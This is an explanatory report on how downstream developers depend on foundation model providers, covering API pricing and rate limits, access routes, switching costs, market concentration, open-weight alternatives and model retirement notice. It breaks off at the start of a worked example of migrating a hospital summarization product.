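# How Application Developers Depend on Foundation Model Providers, and What Access Rules Could Do About It

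## What application developers buy from model providers

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Training one of the strongest costs so much that only a few companies do it. Many more build products such as coding tools, legal research services, and customer support agents on models that others trained. A provider is a company that sells access to a model it controls, and a downstream developer is a company or person that builds a product on someone else's model. Downstream developers usually use the leading commercial models without holding a copy. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers over a paid connection called an application programming interface (API).

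Model providers make many of the best-known AI products themselves. Ramzanali and Rajan point out in *AI Neutrality* (2026) that a product such as ChatGPT combines an application with the model underneath it. OpenAI makes both and also sells the model to outside companies, some of which compete with the application.

### One request, from the editor to the model and back

When a programmer asks Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, to repair a failing test, the editor sends the instruction and the relevant code to Cursor's own servers, which assemble the prompt (the full text that goes to the model). This happens even when the customer brings a separate API key, according to the company's privacy page, which a security engineer quotes in the forum thread *Cursor Privacy Mode with API keys*. Cursor then forwards the prompt to a model company. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, worked out from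 the firm's list of subcontractors that it calls OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and xAI, depending on the user's preference, and keeps its own custom models on Fireworks, a hosting company. Cursor also discloses that it may send background and summarization tasks to OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of which provider the user has selected.

After checking the account, the provider runs the trained model on the prompt, a process called inference. If the model needs a file or a test result, it returns a request to use a tool. Cursor's software carries out the request and sends a new prompt with the result added, so one instruction from the programmer can set off a long series of API requests. Cursor decides what goes into each prompt and what to do with the output. The provider controls and meters everything between the prompt and the output.

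Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 100,000 tokens of code and history and a 2,000-token answer therefore costs $1.10. Coding tools send much of the same material repeatedly, so caching saves them money. If OpenAI still holds 90,000 of those input tokens from an earlier request, it charges a tenth of the usual rate for them and the cost falls to about $0.29, excluding a surcharge for writing to the cache. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request, so a 300,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer costs $6.15.

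Developers also choose a service tier. For the same model, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists half the standard rate for work that can wait and double the standard rate for Fast mode. It also lists separate fees for tools that OpenAI runs, such as $10 per thousand web searches.

Developers who are willing to pay for more use still face caps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and its standard tiers also have monthly spending caps. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists these spending caps as $500 for the Start tier, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. A Start customer may send Claude Opus 5.5 two million uncached input tokens a minute. At the $4 per million listed in Anthropic's *Models overview*, a product running at that rate would reach the $500 cap in just over an hour. The API would then return errors until the first of the next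 month unless Anthropic raised the limit. The largest customers negotiate a tier without a spending cap. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, so a developer on standard terms has no reserved capacity.

The provider also defines the product. It sets the context length, which is how much text the model can take in at once, and limits how much the model can return. Opus 5.5 accepts a million tokens and returns at most 128,000. The developer names a model version in each request, but the provider decides how long that version stays on sale, and some names are aliases that the provider can switch to a different model. OpenAI offers two cybersecurity models under names ending in "latest" and will change both the model and the price behind them as successors appear. Providers also add and remove features. The migration steps in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* include deleting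 the settings that control randomness in the output and, for products that use tools, moving to a newer version of the API. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples, and has closed it to new users.

Some controls exist for safety, such as the classifiers that came with Claude Fable 5, which are programs that screen requests and can decline them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* advises developers to prepare for refusals, retries on another Claude model and new billing rules. Developers cannot switch such controls off and may have to rewrite their software to accommodate them.

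### The layers of supply

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI companies use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. The second layer is cloud computing, in which companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install chips in data centers and rent out computing power. The third is the model layer, which in their account includes the training data, the models, and the means of accessing them. The top layer is applications.

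Shared computing capacity links the layers more tightly than the diagram suggests. A provider trains a model once, but every request uses chips for inference. When chips are short, a provider that also sells applications has to divide the same capacity between its own users and other developers' customers.

A company that works at two or more of these stages is vertically integrated. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each design chips, run a cloud, offer models and sell applications. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models and applications but buy computing from cloud companies, some of which have invested in them. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a competitive supply chain as one with several rivals at each layer and no firm present at more than one. That standard is demanding, since the grocery trade can be competitive even though supermarkets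 sell their own brands beside those of their suppliers.

### Three routes to a model

The simplest route is a direct contract with the provider, under which all the controls just described apply.

A developer can also buy through a cloud company, but conditions such as usage limits depend on who operates the service. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the models and sets the rate limits, while AWS handles login and billing. Through the other service, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the models, sets the quotas and processes the data. Bedrock also offers OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*, those requests do not pass through OpenAI's own hosted service.

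On Bedrock, the provider gives up daily control but still decides whether the cloud company gets the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that those models became generally available there one month after OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft. Until that revision, the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had kept AWS customers from buying them through AWS. OpenAI lists hosted file search, its image generation tool and WebSocket connections (which keep a line open in both directions) among the features that Bedrock lacks. Bedrock's prices in commercial regions match OpenAI's own for equivalent services, so the second seller gives developers another source of capacity and another contract, but little competition on price.

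The last route is an open-weight model, whose parameters a developer can download and run without the maker's continuing permission. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned software platform, offers one in its coding assistant Copilot: Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft host the model on American servers, so Moonshot never receives the prompts and could not switch Copilot's copy off. A maker can still withhold its next model or attach conditions to the download. Ramzanali and Rajan observe, for example, that Meta requires heavy users of its Llama models to sign a license. The developer also has to pay for chips or cloud capacity and check the model. GitHub warns that Kimi may be more prone to harmful output than Copilot's other models.

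| | Direct API | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock | Self-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs inference | Provider | Anthropic | AWS | Developer, or a host it hires |
| Sets usage limits | Provider | Anthropic | AWS | Developer, within its hardware |
| Receives the prompts | Provider | Anthropic | AWS | Developer, or its host |
| New features | First | Usually the same day | On AWS's schedule | When the developer installs them |
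| Power left to the model's maker | Change, restrict or end the service | Change, restrict or end the service | Decide which models AWS may offer | Withhold later models; enforce a license |

### Who sells and who builds

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main sellers of closed models, meaning models whose parameters the company does not release. Each sells a range of models. Anthropic's range runs from Haiku 5.5, with prices starting from $0.10 per million input tokens, to Fable 5.2 at $8, and the company reserves another model, Mythos, for selected organizations. Amazon sells its Nova models, and xAI developed Grok. Makers of open-weight models include Meta in the United States, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. OpenAI has also released some open-weight models.

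Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) reserve the term for those who modify a model, by fine-tuning it or wrapping it in software that extends what it can do. In ordinary commercial use, the term also covers firms that build on a model without modifying it. They explain that providers need downstream developers because the company that trains a model is unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt it for every trade. Startups are a large part of the group. Ramzanali and Rajan estimate that about half the companies in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a startup investor, were making AI applications, mostly on foundation models.

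They also call independent coding tools "wrappers" that would offer little without the models inside. That is fair for a product that adds little to the model, but it understates what a company like Cursor contributes. Cursor builds its own prompts and has custom models, though it also relies on outside suppliers for many of its answers.

GitHub is at the other end. In July 2026 its Copilot offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside one of Microsoft's own, and it drew its Claude models from three hosts. As one of the largest software companies, GitHub can negotiate, and it has an agreement under which Anthropic keeps no data from most Claude requests. But the agreement does not cover the newest model, Claude Fable 5. GitHub accepted Anthropic's terms for that model, under which Anthropic retains prompts and outputs to run its safety classifiers.

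### Bottlenecks and market power

A bottleneck is a stage of supply that everyone further down must pass through and cannot practically avoid. The owner of the only bridge into a market town controls one. If five owners each had a bridge, traders would still need to use one, but each owner would have to compete with the other four. Market power is the ability to raise prices or lower quality for a sustained period without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. Anthropic's complete control over Claude does not by itself establish whether it has power over the market for models.

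Arguments about AI often confuse needing a foundation model with needing a particular provider's model. Ramzanali and Rajan call foundation models a gatekeeper because access to them "can make or break" an application developer's business. That shows that developers need some model, but whether they need a particular provider's depends on how close the substitutes are and how difficult and expensive it is to switch. Prices suggest some rivalry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announced prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth below both the previous version's prices and OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra. But a provider could cut its list price for everyone and still treat one customer badly.

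Some experts think the constant threat of a better model keeps any leader in check. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that this competition may produce a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months at a time. A few months can be enough to ruin a startup. But their argument holds only if the leading model is so far ahead that an application can't keep its customers without it.

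A particular concern about vertically integrated providers is foreclosure, which means shutting out or weakening a rival by denying or degrading an input it needs. Some observers saw foreclosure by outright refusal when Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in 2025. Slower service or a later place in the queue is harder to detect than refusal. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an example from cloud computing, the layer below models. The Federal Trade Commission found that a cloud company gave a startup lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve a model provider it had partnered with.

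Foreclosure costs the provider API income, so it makes financial sense only in some cases. In an invented example, a provider earns $6 a month in API profit on each user of a rival coding tool and $15 on each subscriber to its own. Cutting the rival off pays only if more than 40 percent of the rival's users switch to the provider's tool. If the rival can change to another model with little loss, few of them will switch, and the provider will lose its API income for little in return. Foreclosure is more likely to pay if the rival's product works well with only one model, or if the other providers, which sell coding tools themselves, would rather see the rival fail than supply it.

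When does controlling access to a model let a provider decide which applications survive? Should providers set the rules for that access in their contracts, should courts and competition authorities set them case by case, or should legislators set them in advance?

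## How dependent developers are and what switching costs them

A provider has little power over a developer that can leave cheaply. It is hard to tell how many developers can, partly because people use "dependence" for different situations. Sometimes they mean concentration, where a few providers make most of the sales. Sometimes they mean that a developer has tied its product to one provider and would find it expensive to switch. Other times they mean that no other model can do the job, so switching would not help even if it were free.

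These situations can occur separately. A legal research company that has spent two years adapting its product to one provider depends on that provider, even in a market with ten equal providers. A translation app may not depend on any provider, even if one makes 90 percent of sales, because a free model translates just as well. The developer of a coding tool could have portable software and still be unable to switch if the replacement model fails at repairs the old one could make.

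Market shares measure only concentration. One developer's dependence on a provider is better judged by the developer's switching costs and the share of its traffic that goes to that provider. Cursor has put OpenAI's share of its traffic at about 5 percent. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task and on which models competing products use.

### The parts of a switching cost

Switching cost is what a developer must spend or lose to move from one provider's model to another's. Connecting to the new model is the easy part. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API, lets a developer switch models by changing a name in the request. Routing services like this can also choose a model for each request based on price, speed or other priorities. According to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), OpenRouter had 8 million users in May 2026,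 and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $8 billion.

Yet even on OpenRouter, many users stay with an old model after a better one appears. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls this surprising and suggests that experimenting may cost more than it seems to, users may have built their applications around one model, or the models may differ in ways users care about.

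Much of the work of switching models is getting the product to behave as it did before. Over time, a developer adds instructions to its prompts to prevent one model's particular mistakes. Another model makes different mistakes and may call tools differently, so the developer has to rewrite the prompts, rerun its test cases and pay people to read the answers that software cannot grade. In a medical or legal product, this review can take longer than the programming.

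Fine-tuning does not transfer either. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, explain that the developer uploads its examples to the provider, which trains the model and keeps the fine-tuned version on its own computers. A developer that leaves keeps its examples but loses the model. The examples can be valuable in themselves. Qian and colleagues mention the legal assistant CoCounsel, whose makers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. But the developer would have to pay for training and testing again, and the new provider might not offer fine-tuning.

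When business customers approve a product, they often also approve the companies that will process their data, so a new model provider can lead to a new security review and new contracts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) identifies workflows and staff skills as other things that tie a customer to one supplier, but it doesn't measure any of them. Some users also want a particular model and will leave if the product drops it.

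The amounts in this table are invented.

| Part of the switching cost | Invented amount | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and tools | $150,000 | Software that already supports several models |
| Testing and human review | $200,000 | A large set of automatic tests |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | $100,000 | Using an open-weight model, whose tuned version the developer can keep |
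| Security and compliance approval | $90,000 | Buying through a cloud company that customers have already approved |
| Users who leave | $60,000 | Customers who do not know or care which model they use |
| Total | $600,000 | |

A developer that looks only at money will stay with its provider as long as the extra amount it pays over its planning horizon is less than the switching cost. If *S* is the switching cost, *M* the monthly bill at an equally good rival and *H* the horizon in months, the largest markup the provider can charge without losing the developer is *S* / (*M* × *H*). For example, if switching costs $600,000 and the rival's bill is $200,000 a month, the developer would spend $2.4 million at the rival over 12 months, so the largest markup is 25 percent. The developer would stay at a markup of 20 percent, which adds $480,000 over the year, but leave at 30 percent, which adds $720,000.

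Small developers can be easier to exploit because much of the switching cost does not shrink with the size of the bill. Under this rule, a firm that spends $5,000 a month and would need $60,000 to move could face a markup of 100 percent. The provider can also charge more when a developer expects to replace its model soon. If the larger developer expects to do so in six months, it counts only six months of savings, and the limit on the markup rises from 25 to 50 percent.

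But a developer whose current model is about to be retired has to do some of this work anyway. Suppose moving to the same provider's next model would cost $350,000 in new prompts and testing. Switching to a rival would then cost only $250,000 more, and the limit would fall to about 10 percent. Developers that already run a second model have also paid part of the switching cost.

If a provider added 25 percent to its published price, new customers would go elsewhere because they have no switching cost yet. But it can selectively exploit existing customers by giving them smaller negotiated discounts, lower rate limits or slower service. The same arithmetic applies to worse service if the developer puts a dollar value on the business it loses as a result.

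### How developers respond to new models and prices

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies in the summer of 2025. Over the previous year, 11 percent had switched vendors, 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 percent had not changed models. Even an upgrade requires some retesting, so it should be a relatively easy time to switch vendors, yet most of those who changed models stayed with their provider. Menlo describes switching as relatively easy but increasingly rare. The percentages fit that description, but they would look much the same if developers had stayed because switching was too difficult or expensive.

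Menlo also concluded that companies change models for performance and rarely for price. In its survey from the year before, however, 46 percent of organizations that moved to a new model cited security and safety, 44 percent cited price and 42 percent cited performance (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Usage records avoid some of the problems of surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data from OpenRouter with records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025 to study multi-homing, the use of several suppliers at once. The share of Azure firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to about 50 percent. In June 2025, most of the firms with several models still sent more than 90 percent of their usage to one of them, while a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15 percent.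 Demirer and colleagues think most of these firms were experimenting.

These figures count models rather than providers, so they overstate how many firms use more than one provider. OpenAI's models were the only ones in wide use on Azure at the time, so a firm that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o appears as a multi-homer although it had one provider. The figures also understate multi-homing because they leave out models bought outside Azure. A firm that bought GPT-4o from Azure and Claude directly from Anthropic appears to use a single model.

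*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that multi-homing was common among apps. The two results are compatible because OpenRouter attracts developers who want several models, and its public pages list only the 20 largest users of each model. That group would include a popular coding tool that lets its customers choose between Claude and Gemini, but probably not a company with one internal chatbot.

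Demirer and colleagues also studied how new model releases affected the use of existing models on OpenRouter. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were available in the same marketplace, lost very little. In August 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by a free offer in the coding app Roo Code, but the other leading models continued on their earlier trends. Even this very successful launch did not visibly draw demand away from other providers within about three weeks. However, Demirer and colleagues could see only total usage, so they could not have detected customers leaving GPT-4o if others replaced them.

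Two estimates suggest that usage is moderately sensitive to price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, using 32,539 daily observations. When a host's price was 10 percent higher, its usage was about 11 percent lower. That response is surprisingly weak for identical models, since changing hosts should require almost no rewriting or testing. However, hosts differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software picks the host for many customers. The estimate covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't directly show what happens when Anthropic or OpenAI raises a price.

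*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, includes closed models and covers 53 models from 11 providers over the 27 weeks to February 2026. Because the prices of individual models barely moved, Lisk grouped each provider's models into flagship, balanced and value products and estimated demand for those. A 10 percent price increase reduced a product's usage by about 8 percent, which would raise the provider's revenue. This figure depends heavily on an assumption about how much usage takes place outside OpenRouter. Under a different assumption, usage drops by 11 percent and revenue falls.

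Lisk's other result is more reliable. When the price of one product rose by 10 percent, usage of another product in the same group (open-weight or closed) rose by about 1.3 percent on average, while usage of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1 percent. So at least until early 2026, closed models on OpenRouter competed mainly with other closed models.

### Market shares and their weaknesses

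The most widely quoted market shares also come from Menlo Ventures. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40 percent of what companies spent on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Their 2023 estimates were 50 percent for OpenAI, 12 percent for Anthropic and 7 percent for Google.

Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic, the firm it ranks first. It surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies on which models handled their work, weighted the answers by the size of each application and compared the results with published financial figures. Nobody outside Menlo can check the weights, which leaves room for error. The survey is also a year old, in a market where the order of the leading firms has changed more than once.

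Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimate that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, with $19 billion going to applications and $18 billion to infrastructure. Only $12.5 billion of the infrastructure total went to model APIs. The rest paid for training and for tools that store data and coordinate models. Ramzanali and Rajan present the full $37 billion as spending on access to foundation models, which overstates that market about threefold, though their argument does not depend on its size. A footnote in their paper gives $8.4 billion for API spending, but that figure comes from Menlo's July 2025 report and predates the full-year estimate.

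Even the correct figure is incomplete, since Menlo says its total leaves out inference served by clouds such as AWS and Azure, an important route to closed models. Estimates of AI revenue also vary by source. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025 and finds that the largest is about forty times the smallest.

OpenRouter's ranking is quite different. In Lisk's data, Google, xAI and Anthropic processed the most tokens, with OpenAI fourth. By August 2026, Axios reported, the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open, OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. These rankings count tokens, and cheap models process many tokens for little money. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but more than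 95 percent of the revenue. It also estimates that OpenRouter makes up slightly less than 1 percent of the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to be startups, programmers and people who shop around.

A provider can have a high share of one kind of work even if its customers could easily switch. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration on OpenRouter with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Translation was the most concentrated use, at nearly 8,000, while programming scored between 3,000 and 5,000. But translators used the least capable models and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens, so they would have many alternatives if their favorite model became expensive. Programmers used the most capable models on average, so a provider could have more power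 over them even with a smaller share of their work.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

No provider can cut a developer off from an open-weight model by ending a contract. If a developer has a dispute with one host, it can use the same model through another and keep its prompts and most of its test results. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models were each available from at least ten hosting companies, according to Demirer and colleagues. Open-weight models also cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

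If benchmark scores were all that mattered, developers would leave closed models in large numbers under the break-even rule. The developer with a bill of $200,000 a month could pay $20,000 instead and save $2.16 million in a year, several times its $600,000 switching cost. Nagle and Yue found that many customers nevertheless used closed models when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimate that these customers could together have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, assuming a total market of about $35 billion. The same proportion of the $12.5 billion that Menlo later reported for model APIs is about $9 billion.

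Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models may explain the unused savings, but they cannot separate these effects. Benchmarks may also fail to measure some of the qualities customers pay for. A model that scores well on short test questions can still fail at a long programming task. In that case, the unused savings partly reflect a real difference in quality, not just lock-in.

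Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail:

- *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag on one benchmark index shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026.
- The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, a difference in capability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
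- Nagle and Yue found in November 2025 that open models usually caught up with closed ones on key benchmarks within three to six months, and that the time was getting shorter.
- Menlo Ventures gave a longer lag, nine to 12 months, in July 2025.

The shortest of these lags probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions were public and eight to ten months on private ones. Model developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. A three-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when models are improving faster.

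For many products, a model a few months behind the best is good enough. Demirer and colleagues found that 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models clearly less capable than the best one available. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain the most ground in repetitive automation. Coding tools are in a harder position because their customers compare them with tools that run the newest closed models, including the providers' own. Customers that refuse Chinese models, even when an American company hosts them, have fewer open models to choose from, since Chinese companies had made many of the best recent ones, as Menlo noted in 2025.

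Open models have recently begun to put more pressure on closed ones. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, but fell back to 25 percent by December. In the summer of 2026 they took the top five places there. Axios also reports that average token prices fell steeply from mid-May, as the leading labs cut prices to win back business. In 2025, by contrast, the prices of closed models hardly ever changed after launch. Lisk's finding of almost no substitution between open and closed models predates this shift and may no longer hold.

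### Natural monopoly and the turnover of leaders

Some economists and lawyers doubt that competition among providers can last. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Railways and water pipes are standard examples, because a second network doubles the fixed cost without doubling the number of passengers or households. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Narechania (2022), a RAND report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), and Vipra and Korinek for the view that the foundation model market has features of a natural monopoly.

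Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, start from the very high cost of training, which does not depend on the number of customers. Serving one more customer costs little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $5 billion, serving it costs $2 per million tokens, and customers want two quadrillion tokens. One firm could serve them all at an average cost of $4.50 per million tokens. If two firms each trained a model and served half the customers, each firm's average cost would be $7. Vipra and Korinek add that one company can make several related models more cheaply than separate companies can, that early entrants have an advantage, and that data, computing power and talent are scarce.

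This argument depends heavily on the size of the market. If customers wanted ten times as many tokens, the average cost would be $2.25 for one firm and $2.50 for each of two firms, and buyers might gladly pay the difference to have a choice. The tendency toward monopoly persists only if training costs keep growing about as fast as demand. Vipra and Korinek expect one or a small number of producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

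The second half of that forecast has proved largely accurate. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 makers of open-weight models on OpenRouter by December 2025 and 90 companies that ran models for customers. The lowest price for a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had fallen a thousandfold in two years.

The leaders at the frontier have changed repeatedly. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a commanding lead in September 2023 and that 16 laboratories had surpassed it by November 2024. The paper concludes that the market is fiercely competitive. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of its ten leading models in December, which handled about 60 percent of its tokens, had existed in February.

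The leader changed, but the market stayed about as concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Menlo's market-share estimates for 2025 give an index of about 2,800, and its 2023 estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone give about 2,700. OpenAI lost nearly half its share in those two years. Demirer and colleagues counted ten sellers of closed models in both April and December 2025. The evidence fits a small group of firms that overtake one another better than it fits either a natural monopoly or a market that new firms can easily enter.

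Such a group could still produce the serial monopoly that Ramzanali and Rajan warn of, in which one monopolist soon replaces another and developers never have a real choice.

This description fits better when one model leads by more and for longer. It is plausible for the period when, according to Demirer and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led by a wide margin for roughly a year. Since the spring of 2024, the lead has changed more often, usually by small margins. When the second-best model is nearly as good, the leader can charge little more than the developer's switching cost allows. Coding is a partial exception. Menlo credits Anthropic with almost 18 months at the top of the coding rankings and 54 percent of the coding market in 2025, so Anthropic was hard for a company like Cursor to do without for much longer than a few months.

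Ramzanali and Rajan also argue that short leads can compound into lasting control, particularly if models become better than people at improving models. OpenAI had a year's head start with GPT-4, but competitors caught up. That experience is a weaker guide to a market in which the leading model does much of the research on its successor, because the lead itself would then help the leading company improve faster.

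## Model retirements, unannounced changes and outages

Developers who stay with one provider still have to keep changing models, because providers stop serving old ones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and shut it off 14 months later. Google offered Gemini 3.7 Flash on its developer API for only eight weeks. While a model is still available, the provider can change the software around it without changing the model's name. The whole service can also go down.

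### Version names and retirement dates

A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one version that is supposed to stay the same. Using a dated name in requests is called pinning. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a product that used it changed models at least twice in four months without anyone editing its code.

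Model names are easy to misread. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* concerned only chatgpt-4o-latest, a name for the chat version whose underlying model could change. OpenAI planned to serve the dated versions of GPT-4o for another 11 months. In a forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the short name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version behind it shut down. It will not, because OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both. Even a name that looks fixed can be redirected to a different model. After Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, the old name led to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

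Deprecation is a provider's notice that it will retire a model. The model normally keeps working until its retirement date, after which OpenAI and Anthropic reject requests for it. Google has recently forwarded many such requests to a newer model instead. Forwarding may keep a product running, but on a model its developer may never have tested. Rejecting requests disrupts the product more, but the developer will notice it.

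### How much notice developers get

OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods. Google's *Gemini deprecations* instead listed shutdown dates for individual models, and for some it gave only the earliest possible month.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models; three for specialized variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | Less if safety or compliance requires it |
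| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Also lists a tentative earliest retirement date, usually a year after release |
| Google | No general minimum | Dates for individual models, which Google sometimes moves |

The notice developers received varied more than these policies suggest. The dates below come from the companies' own lists and release notes. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces these for Google's most recent changes.

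| Model | Notice | End of service | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 103 |
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 0 |
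| GPT-4o | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 |

Anthropic has kept its promise of minimum notice, but now gives little more than that. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the notices it sent between January and October 2025 gave developers 76 to 189 days, while every notice since December 2025 has given them 60 to 62 days. The earliest retirement dates partly make up for the shorter notice. A company that builds on Claude Fable 5.2 today knows that Anthropic does not plan to retire it before November 2027.

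OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The six-month minimum seems to apply to those last two, since neither is a preview or an obvious specialized variant.

Google's dates have been the hardest to plan around. When Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on August 13, Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks Google's documentation, recorded an introductory price that would last until the end of the year and no shutdown date. On October 8, Google announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash had replaced it and that requests for the old model were already going to the new one. Customers of Google's enterprise platform were better off, since Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model in mid-November.

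With Gemini 2.5, developers could lose out by migrating early or by waiting. In the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a developer with both models in production was preparing for a June 2026 deadline but could find only preview models to replace them. Google later moved the retirement date on its enterprise platform to October, according to Releasebot's *Vertex AI Updates & Release Notes*, and kept the models on the developer API even longer. Teams that had rushed to meet the June deadline had migrated months earlier than necessary. On September 18, Google closed the models to new users but said they "are not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. Six weeks later, teams that had relied on this statement were given 29 days' notice of the models' retirement.

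Developers who buy model access through another company may have different deadlines. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule for Claude, so its customers may have longer. The cloud company DigitalOcean normally gives customers only 14 days' notice before retiring a model, although it may adjust this for models from providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers also need to warn their own customers. Before Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the automation company Make told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using the models would fail.

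Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. It has committed to the long-term preservation of their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. This may matter a great deal to historians and researchers, but it does not help a company whose product needs the model to keep running. The company does not receive the weights, and after retirement Anthropic no longer runs the model to answer its requests. OpenAI comes closer to meeting this need because it sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, though developers have to ask its sales team and OpenAI does not promise that everyone can have it.

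### Moving a product to a new model

Suppose a company sells software that summarizes hospital discharge notes for nurses, and its provider announces plans to retire the model the software uses. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company first needs a test set. It collects 500 notes, removes the patients' identities and has nurses write down what each summary must contain. Routine notes alone would not be enough, so it adds rare ones in which a mistake could hurt someone, such as a note that mentions a drug allergy only once.

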